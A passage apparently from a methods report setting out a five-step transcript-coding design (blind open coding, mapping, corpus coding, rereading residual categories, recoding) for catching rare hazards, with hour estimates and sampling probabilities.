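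5. A named person decides which categories to add, split or merge. Coders then recode the affected transcripts, and the team publishes counts for subcategories as well as totals.

The table shows what each step contributes. The hours are rough guesses based on 10 minutes to open-code a transcript, 3 minutes to code or reread one using a list of categories, and 5 minutes to read one in a residual category.

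| Step | How it prevents absorption | What can still go wrong | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind open coding | No category is available to stretch | The sample misses rare hazards, and all three coders may share a blind spot | 150 |
| 2. Mapping | Shows gaps in the list before the main coding | A mapper accepts a loose match | 16 |
| 3. Coding the corpus | Several labels and a comment box keep a second problem visible | Coders still prefer a category that nearly fits | 500 |
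| 4. Rereading | Finds neglected leftovers and misfiled cases | The reader doesn't recognise the hazard, or the sample misses it | 79 |
| 5. Revising and recoding | Corrects earlier counts and keeps small categories visible in the results | Comparisons with earlier reports need care | 50 |

The figure for step 4 assumes 300 transcripts in the residual categories, and the one for step 5 assumes 1,000 to recode. Coding with a fixed list would take the 500 hours in step 3 anyway, so the other steps add 295 hours, or 59 per cent. This percentage falls as the corpus grows. With 100,000 transcripts, the open coding, the mapping and the rereading of the twelve categories take as long as before. If the residual categories and the recoding grow tenfold, the extra work is about 970 hours on top of 5,000, or 19 per cent. If software does the main coding, the added steps become most of the human work,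 which may make them harder to get funded.

The sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including a hazard that appears in 1 in 100 transcripts, but only a 26 per cent chance of including one that appears in 1 in 1,000. The team must therefore rely mostly on the leftovers and the rereading to find rare hazards.

Reading only the cases in the residual category is the most efficient approach if the aim is just to learn that a hazard exists. Suppose that coders put each case of an unlisted hazard in that category with probability 0.2, independently of the other cases. With 30 cases, at least one will almost certainly end up there, and with 5 cases the chance is 67 per cent. One case is enough to start a provisional category, but to count the hazard the team still needs to reread and recode the data, because most of the cases are under other labels.

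The calculation fails if the coders don't act independently. Once the team has decided in a meeting that a plea to stay counts as psychological abuse, coders put every later plea under nonviolent crimes instead of among the leftovers. Blind open coding protects against this because the open coders weren't at the meeting and haven't read its minutes. A team that can't spare 150 hours could have one person openly code 100 transcripts in about 17 hours. That person would miss a good deal more but would still be free of the team's habits.

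The design also lets a team compare the two methods with little extra work. Before anyone revises the list, a separate group of coders can apply the original twelve categories to the same 300 transcripts that the open coders read without a list. This takes about 15 hours for each coder. The team can then count how many of the hazards found by the open coders are missing from the second group's results, and see which categories that group assigned to the transcripts containing them.
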